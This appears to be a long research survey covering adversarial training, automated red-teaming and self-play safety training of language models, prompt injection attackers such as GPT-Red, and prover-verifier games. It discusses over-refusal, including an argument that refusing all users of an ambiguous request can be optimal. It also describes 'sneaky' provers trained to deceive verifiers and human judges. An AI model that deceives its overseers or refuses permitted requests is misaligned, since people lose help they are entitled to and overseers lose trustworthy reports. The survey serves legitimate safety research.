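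Another account compares the collapse to a backdoor. According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), the classifier overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, much as a model with a planted backdoor responds to a hidden pattern. This would explain why the collapsed model in the experiments by Robey and colleagues was right on 94% of FGSM-altered images but only 75% of clean ones, since the attack must have been revealing the correct class. The account is compatible with Pan's, which explains why training does not undo what the classifier learns.

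Developers have many ways to make collapse less likely. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including random starting points for the attack and step sizes that adapt during training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET, which removes label information from the attack, nearly matched multi-step training with averaged weights. LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after about 43 minutes of training, compared with 50.5% after 117 minutes for the multi-step method. Other fixes remain unreliable. ELLE, which encourages the loss surface to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

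### When several perturbations are equally bad

Even if the attacker finds an exact worst-case perturbation, the gradient there can give the defender a direction that raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. This can happen when the worst-case perturbation is not unique. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this, refuting what Madry and colleagues had stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. The corollary was that the gradient at any worst-case perturbation, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

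The counterexample in co-author Volkan Cevher's lecture slides is f = xy at x = 0, the function used earlier to illustrate ties. The defender is already at its optimum there, so no direction could help. A constructed example with two weights shows that the problem also arises when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations give the same loss, and the gradients of that loss with respect to the weights are (1, 2) for the first and (1, −2) for the second. If the defender uses the first gradient and steps by −t(1, 2), the loss from the first perturbation falls by 5t, but the loss from the second rises by 3t. The attacker then switches to the second perturbation, so the worst-case loss rises by 3t.

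Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for the direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text, explains that DDi finds several adversarial examples for each input and combines their gradients with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the two-weight example, weighting the gradients equally gives (1, 0), and a step of −t(1, 0) lowers both losses by t.

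How much this matters depends on how often ties occur. Cevher's slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show attacks from different starting points reaching clearly different perturbations of the same image, with losses clustered around one high value. This is good evidence of near-ties, which can cause the same problem when a training step is large enough to make the attacker switch perturbations.

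Ordinary training can still make progress through such switches. In the two-weight example, the defender's next step uses the second gradient, and after both steps each loss has fallen by 2t. DDi also lowers each loss by 2t in two steps. A single step can therefore raise the worst-case loss without doing lasting harm, at least when the gradients change slowly.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalization, two standard components of image classifiers, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. Their correction to the theorem is valid regardless of these results, but it hasn't produced a better way to train the networks people use.

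### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy has risen a lot since these methods appeared, mostly for other reasons. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record. It used the TRADES loss and an ordinary 10-step attack, with a larger network and 300 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.3% on attacked images and 93.6% on clean ones.

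These scores aren't comparable with the 44% to 50% that small networks reach without extra data. Pan and Yao also warn that very large synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate results. Still, conventional adversarial training has reached a record 74% even with its imperfect attacker, far above the levels at which Robey and colleagues compared objectives.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict accuracy on attacked images will plateau near 90% as training scales up. They estimated that reaching human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. People also score around 90% on these images, because roughly a tenth of the perturbations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. For those images, the min-max problem is wrong because it requires the defender to keep a label that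 a careful person would reject.

Robustness also still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the 98 models are on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. The average gap is 7.6 points when each model is compared with an ordinary classifier of the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

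Researchers have not settled on one explanation for robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews theories based on the amount of labeled data, the complexity of the functions a robust classifier must represent, and the stability of training. The mechanism of catastrophic overfitting is clearer because every account involves a training attack that no longer finds the classifier's weaknesses. Testing the classifier with multi-step attacks on held-out images usually reveals that failure, and it takes far less compute than using the same attacks throughout training.

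## Red-teaming and safety training of language models

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, usually so that its developer can fix the failures before someone exploits them. The developer is the leader in this game because releasing a model commits them to its weights, and attackers follow by adapting their prompts to get harmful answers from it. An image attacker may change each pixel only slightly, but someone attacking a language model can send any text. Nobody can compute the worst case over all texts, so every training method uses a stand-in for the attacker's best response.

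### Who leads

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat the contest as a race to find a vulnerability. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m. An attacker who spends effort a finds it at rate ra and can then exploit it until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ on average. If the exploit earns v per unit of time and effort costs c per unit, the attacker's expected profit is

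(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response, a* = (√(vrm/(cμ)) − m)/r, or zero if this is negative.

A defender that ignores this response can misjudge the benefit of raising m, as a constructed example shows. With v = 16 and the other constants equal to 1, the attacker's best effort is a* = 4√m − m. At m = 1, its effort is 3 and it wins the race 75% of the time. If the defender raises m to 4 and assumes the effort will stay at 3, it expects the attacker to win 43% of the time. The attacker instead raises its effort to 4 and wins 50% of the time, so the defender has overestimated the benefit. At m = 16, the same assumption predicts that the attacker will win 16% of the time. In fact it never wins, because searching is no longer worthwhile, so the defender has underestimated the benefit.

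Other formulations change the order of moves. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the attacker the outer player of a bilevel problem, because the model sees each prompt before it answers. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) makes the defender lead in every turn of a conversation, because the attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. These descriptions are compatible, because the model picks its answer after the prompt arrives, using a rule the developer fixed long before.

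If a model could choose its answer to each prompt separately, the order of play would hardly matter. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender's best policy would then not depend on the attacker's. The follower in sequential preference games has the same property. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts and learns from a limited sample of them, so the attacker matters largely because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

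### Four stand-ins for the attacker

| Stand-in | What adapts during training | What is missing from the response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of harmful prompts | Nothing | All of it |
| Frozen attacker model | The prompts, which it writes afresh for each request | Any change of strategy as the defender improves |
| Human red-teaming, then retraining | People's strategies, between rounds | The response to the retrained model |
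| Joint training | The attacker's weights | The rest of the attacker's optimization, and the defender's anticipation of it |

According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), fixed sets of attacks are small, and models trained on them quickly overfit to the attack patterns they contain. Evaluations on fixed attacks share this weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to each defense broke 12 well-known defenses, fully or substantially.

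Human red-teaming in rounds resembles the repeated retraining of the two firms, since each new model is trained against the attacks on the last one. Majumdar and Chavan work out when such rounds are enough. They assume that there are N possible attacks, that each unresolved attack has a probability of at least ε of being discovered in every round, that every discovery leads to a working repair, and that later updates never undo a repair. The chance that at least one attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With a million attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,840 rounds give 99% confidence that none is left.

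Repairs that generalize save far more time than faster discovery. If each round finds one of 1,000 attacks at random and fixes only that one, repairing all of them takes 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of equal size and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes 29 rounds. If longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks, each attack still eventually gets a repair, but there may never be a time when all of them have one. It is also a strong assumption that repairs last, because further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

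### Self-play step by step

In joint training, the attacker learns while the defender does. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam:

1. The algorithm draws a request from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites the request. It should disguise a harmful request without changing its intent, and make a harmless one look suspicious.
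3. The model, as defender, answers the rewritten prompt. Each role reasons privately before it writes.
4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The defender gains a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both rewards.
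6. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights, after normalizing the rewards separately for each role.

The method is based on a zero-sum game in which the defender maximizes a safety score and the attacker minimizes it. If a refusal always scores zero, the defender's average score at a Nash equilibrium cannot be negative for any prompt. If it were negative for some prompt, the attacker would send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing. Wen and colleagues require a best response to each prompt separately, which extends the guarantee from the average score to the score of every answer the defender might give. A model that refuses everything also meets both guarantees, so neither ensures that the model is useful.

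The game in training differs slightly from the one in the theorem because the attacker earns an extra reward, absent from the defender's objective, for preserving the original intent. The training game is therefore not exactly zero-sum, so the response term that the algorithm omits may not be zero.

Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. "Ordinary answers" means the defender was also trained on the starting model's own answers to everyday and other harmless requests, which preserves its conversational quality. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are fixed sets of test prompts.

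| Training | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary answers | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary answers | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
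| Self-play, no private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play makes the model safer than defender-only training in both pairs of rows, though the model answers slightly fewer harmless prompts. Self-play also processes about 50% more training samples, which could account for some of the gain. Private reasoning is not essential for this model, since the variant without it (bottom row) resists attacks better than the full method and has almost the same win rate. Llama-3.1-8B does need private reasoning, as it answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts without it, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

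### How much the attacker's training adds

Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender and argue that the game should not be zero-sum. An attacker that earns whatever the defender loses can succeed by making the defender write gibberish. Their attacker earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge model compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method, AdvGame, cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also did much better than Self-RedTeam against two automated attacks that adapt to the model, and about the same against a third that doesn't produce readable text.

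Most of that advantage may come from other parts of the design. When Paulus and colleagues froze the attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when the training text came from the current models instead of running averages of their weights.

In *MAGIC*, freezing the attacker instead lowered attack success on the same benchmark, from 19.8% to 12.7%. But the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. It answered 81.2% of them, compared with 94.5% after full training.

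These comparisons between frozen and trained attackers use test prompts written in advance, so they measure how well each defender generalizes to prompts that were not adapted to it. A more direct test would train a new attacker on the same budget against each finished defender and compare the success rates.

### Attackers that narrow

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, credit them with introducing this approach. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that such attackers often lost variety, which was the approach's main weakness. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) found that without a reward for diversity, its attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and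 Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded attacks for differing from earlier ones.

The attacker's objective favors narrowing to the most reliable prompts. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal attacker multiplies each prompt's starting probability by exp(success rate/β). If β is 0.005, a prompt that always works is boosted about 22,000 times as much as one that works 95% of the time. Sending one reliable prompt is a best response, but it makes poor training data because a defender that trains against one of several nearly equal attacks can stay vulnerable to the others, as with tied perturbations of an image. Narrowing also breaks the assumption that every unresolved attack keeps some chance of discovery.

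A defender that keeps changing can push the attacker to vary its tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, a single tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically retrains the target on the prompts that have succeeded so far, which removes the reward for repeating them, and resets the attacker to its starting weights. Models trained on the resulting prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks from a range of methods, compared with 91.0% for the best earlier method, with only 6% more computation.

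Joint training does not always keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a few framings, and two techniques for keeping its word choices varied did not solve the problem. In three runs, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared how far apart attacks on the same request were before and after training. After 12 rounds, the trained attackers retained 61% to 63% of the original spread. Their first attempts succeeded against the original defender 58% to 85% of the time, up from at most 4%. The attacks had also grown longer, which explains part of the lost spread. Among attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the spread remained.

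Tava did not run a comparison with a frozen defender, so the experiment cannot show whether joint training slowed the narrowing. Joint training may have done so, since Liu and colleagues compared their attacker with one trained alone, whereas Tava compared its attacker with the untrained one. Tava's defender also learned slowly, from at most 96 examples per round. Attacks on the current defender succeeded about 4% of the time early in training and 40% near the end, so training put little pressure on the attacker to change the attacks that worked.

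### Attackers with a limited budget

A learned attacker also stops improving when its training ends, while people who attack the released model can keep improving their methods. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation spent on adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. Larger models narrowed this disadvantage for the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending.

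More defense training cannot always make up for a weak training attacker. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses data from Howe and colleagues on the adversarial training of spam classifiers of several sizes to calculate how much computation is needed to reduce attack success to 10%. None of the models trained against the weaker of two attacks reached this target. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore reports risk as a function of the attacker's computation, which shows how quickly a defense fails as the attacker uses more.

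OpenAI has tried to close the gap with a much larger attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. It specializes in prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the model. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting one, so it adapts within each attempt as well as through training. It also trains against a variety of defenders that are being trained at the same time, which makes it less likely to rely on the quirks of one model.

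GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded more often than human red-teamers in scenarios from a 2025 competition. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved and expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker.

### Refusing harmless requests

A stronger attacker can also make the defender too cautious. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless prompts that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusal that spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

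One cause is the choice of training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that rewarding safety on harmful prompts alone taught a model to refuse even harmless ones, and that mixing in harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness improved the trade-off. The harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that models learn to refuse when they see words such as "inject" or "execute", which are routine in database work. In one experiment, training with general-purpose harmless prompts raised refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts from 10% to 67%. This is why Self-RedTeam's attacker also disguises harmless requests as suspicious ones.

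Over-refusal can also be the defender's best choice. Suppose 1,000 people send the same ambiguous request, 50 of them with harmful intent. Answering a harmless user is worth 1, answering a harmful user is worth −9, and refusing is worth 0. Answering everyone is then worth 950 − 450 = 500. But if the model answers this wording and refuses others, more attackers will use it. If the number of harmful users rises to 200 and the number of harmless users stays at 950, answering everyone is worth 950 − 1,800 = −850. A developer who anticipates this will train the model to refuse everyone, including the 950 harmless users. The argument by Paulus and colleagues requires that the best answer depend on the attacker, and it does here because the prompt does not reveal the user's intent. If the model can give a safe partial answer, that is better than either answering fully or refusing.

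Estimates of how often safety-trained models refuse harmless prompts vary with the evaluation. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after Self-RedTeam training. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code, used a different judge, and measured 72.8%. The model they trained with their own method answered 69.9% on the same test, down from 98.8% before training. On XSTest, however, it answered slightly more harmless prompts than before.

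## Prover-verifier games: who commits first

Red-teaming looks for failures that a judge can recognize. When an answer is too hard to judge directly, a developer can have a strong model, the prover, argue for it and train a weaker, trusted model, the verifier, to check the argument. The prover learns to write whatever the verifier accepts. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) works out which player has to commit first for the verifier's judgments to be reliable.

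### Eight orderings

Each problem is a yes-or-no question. The prover studies it and sends a message, and the verifier then gives a probability v that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover always argues for yes, so its loss is −log v. The players' goals therefore agree when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

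The aim is a protocol that is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

A player commits when it fixes its strategy, which in practice is the weights of a neural network. The prover always sends its message before the verifier answers. The orderings differ in which player commits first, and in whether the players learn the instance and its correct answer before or after that. "Good" in the table means complete and sound.

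| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, instance | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
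| Instance, both players at once | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

In the bottom four rows, the verifier picks its strategy after receiving the instance. If the correct answer is yes, the verifier can adopt the rule "always answer yes", which has zero loss. That rule ignores the prover and is useless for any other instance.

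The top two rows work because the verifier has to choose one rule for all instances before the prover looks for weaknesses in it. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one complete and sound rule is available. If the verifier commits to such a rule, the prover's best response is to send valid proofs of true claims, and it cannot prove false ones, so the verifier's loss is zero. Under any other rule, there is some true claim the prover cannot prove or some false claim it can, so the loss is positive. The verifier therefore minimizes its loss exactly when it commits to a complete and sound rule.

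This argument has a small gap when the prover picks its strategy before seeing the instance. A perfectly sound verifier assigns zero probability to "yes" on false claims, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does, and it has no reason to prove the true ones. Keeping the verifier's probabilities slightly above zero, as Anil and colleagues do in training, makes the loss finite, so the prover can lower it by proving true claims.

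When the prover leads, it does better by sending messages that carry no information. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct answer is yes when x = 1, and the verifier sees only the message. If the prover reports x honestly, the verifier learns to believe it and gives yes a probability of zero whenever x = 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier's best response is to give yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

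Let v be the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. However the prover communicates, a fully trained verifier's v averages out to the true share of yes answers. The prover's loss, −log v, is convex, so its average is lowest when v is the same every time, which happens when the prover's messages carry no information about the answer. If the loss were 1 − v, the messages would not change the prover's average loss, because it would depend only on the average of v.

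If both players choose at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But the game has another equilibrium, in which the prover sends blanks and the verifier ignores them. The prover has no reason to send proofs that the verifier won't read, and the verifier gains nothing by reading blanks.

### A response term that does harm

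Leaving out the response term hurt the leader in most of the earlier cases, but Anil and colleagues' analysis of gradient training shows a case where developers should want the leader to leave it out. They use the example where x is 0 or 1, and let the prover send only the true value or a blank.

Suppose the prover currently reports the true value half the time and sends a blank otherwise. With a little regularization (a weight of 0.1 in their formula), a fully adapted verifier gives yes a probability of 92% after the message "1" and 50% after a blank. The slope of the prover's loss, as it sends "1" more often when x = 1, has two parts:

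- With the verifier fixed, the slope is −0.61, because "1" is more convincing than a blank.
- The response term is +0.83. If the prover proves more of the true claims, a blank becomes a sign that the claim is false, and the verifier trusts blanks less.

The total is +0.23, so a prover that anticipates the verifier's response stops proving true claims, while one that ignores that response proves more of them. Anil and colleagues show that without the response term, training ends with the prover sending "1" whenever x = 1 and the verifier answering yes only to that message.

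The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. By training speed, then, the prover leads and the verifier follows, which is the order that fails in the table. The protocol still emerges because the prover's updates treat the verifier as fixed and ignore how it will respond, just as the leading firm did when it followed only its direct gradient.

### Training with a cooperative prover

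Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating updates to find a Nash equilibrium, because training directly for the verifier-led equilibrium requires a response term that takes too much computation. They had proved that every verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium in this game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it was a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

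To check the verifier, they froze it and optimized against it, either by training the prover further or by adjusting the messages directly. This approximates the prover's best response. High accuracy during training would be weaker evidence, because the verifier might have learned to spot some habit the prover shows when it argues for a false claim.

One of their two tasks was the example above, with 16 possible messages. In the other, each 10-by-10-pixel image contained one red or blue plus sign, and the prover argued that it was blue. The verifier could examine only the part of the image specified in the prover's message. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected the claim.

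Other verifiers were trained with provers that always argued for the correct answer. The prover and verifier then had the same objective, just as the leading firm assumed that its rival also wanted to maximize joint profit. Once frozen, all the verifiers accepted every true claim, and the table shows how they did on false ones.

| Task | Optimized against the verifier | Trained in the game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
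|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit messages | Prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| One-bit messages | Messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding the plus | Prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding the plus | Messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The paper calls these figures precision in some places and specificity in others. Precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, could not have been below 0.5 here, because half the claims were true and the verifiers accepted all of those. The figures must be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The cooperatively trained verifiers therefore accepted every false claim once the prover tried to deceive them. They had never seen an argument for a false claim in training, so they could treat the message itself as the answer.

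The 0.99 is a favorable estimate, because the verifier's performance on the image task fluctuated throughout training and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. Before the game began, they also trained the prover to solve the task, so that its early messages would be informative enough for the verifier to use. This makes training less likely to settle into a state where the verifier ignores the prover.

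### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their prover writes a full solution to a grade-school math problem, and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The researchers wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility, and used a small verifier as a stand-in for a person.

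The prover is one model with two prompts. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mix solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
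2. A new prover learns by reinforcement against that verifier, playing each role half the time.
3. The new prover's solutions join the mix for the next verifier.

Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the data carry over. Pooling the data and restarting the policy was also the most effective combination in the four-round RLHF experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium is again equivalent to completeness and soundness, provided the prover can represent every way of answering. The training rounds only approximate that equilibrium. Each verifier learns from past provers without anticipating the next one, so the procedure resembles repeatedly retraining the two firms.

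The theorem also requires that a solution fitting the prover's assigned role always earn more reward than one that doesn't. A reward that followed this rule worked poorly. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize their styles instead of checking the mathematics. The reward they adopted breaks the rule by giving −1 to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fits the role, and a smaller penalty to a solution that doesn't fit but scores slightly above average. Under this reward, a small classifier could separate the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

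The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against each round's verifier, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures.

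A later paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), used a much weaker test of soundness. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, without training either model. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. The rate was 9.1% when the prompt also told the prover that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defense. The paper points out that these figures cover two fixed strategies and do not set an upper bound on how often an adaptive prover could succeed.

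The same structure can apply when one model answers questions using material that others find. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the model that writes the answer leads by committing to a threshold for accepting material, and two searchers, one helpful and one sneaky, respond. In an idealized version that can be solved exactly, the sneaky searcher is central to determining the threshold.

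### What human judges could check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

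In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they gave almost 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds of the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems.

The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The study therefore shows that people could catch honest errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they could resist a prover that was trying to mislead them. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, whose accuracy on those solutions fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues consider the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice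 or fatigue could have affected the results.

If the decline is real, it may mean that the sneaky prover has learned subtler errors, which fool people more often in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such errors could help train models that write critiques. But the decline would also mean that a verifier can become more robust without the people it stands in for becoming harder to fool.

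Playing the game without assigned roles did not produce the same benefit. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary RLHF, the verifiers still became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but human accuracy did not change significantly. The human accuracy result also comes from the pilot.

### The cost in accuracy

The game-trained prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the game-trained prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

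Part of the tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same solution that has to persuade the verifier, so useful but messy reasoning can lower its reward. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may therefore be too pessimistic. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn that reasoning into a clear justification.

Newer models show signs of a similar trade-off. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models increasingly long portions of the written reasoning of 12 open models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked eleventh on helpfulness. But the relation is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking had the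 third-highest accuracy and ranked first on helpfulness. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that training for correctness caused the pattern.

Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites each solution, either faithfully, keeping the solver's answer, or sneakily, arguing for a wrong answer. The verifier must accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, including the solver's mistakes when the translator conveys them faithfully. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-led equilibria of this game are exactly those with a faithful translator and a complete and sound protocol. Completeness here requires only that the verifier accept the solver's correct answers, so the solver can make mistakes.

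Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the gap between 22.3% and 56.9%.

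The translator's final answer matches the solver's almost automatically, because the translator's prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it. Whether the tax has disappeared depends on whether the translations are legible, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. One of their published examples gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The original translator adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translator calculates 126 and then states the answer 168 without showing the addition. Kim and Lee present the shorter solution as an improvement, but it omits a step that a checker needs.

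### Allowing for errors

The theorem that favors a verifier who commits first assumes that a perfect protocol is available. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows why this assumption matters. In computer science, a proof system can make some errors and still be valid, as long as its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than one. The completeness error is the highest chance of rejecting a true claim despite an honest proof, and the soundness error is the highest chance of accepting a false claim from any prover.

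Hammond and Adam-Day state that once errors are possible, a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium of the game of Anil and colleagues, and an equilibrium need not be valid. Part of their counterexample fails as written, because the prover could do better with another of its listed strategies. A simpler constructed example shows both problems. Suppose 95% of instances are ordinary and 5% are unusual, with true and false claims equally common in each group. The prover has only one possible message per instance, and the verifier chooses at random, with weights it sets, among three rules:

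- Rule A is right on every ordinary instance and wrong on every unusual one.
- Rule B is right on everything except ordinary false claims, which it accepts.
- Rule C is right on everything except ordinary true claims, which it rejects.

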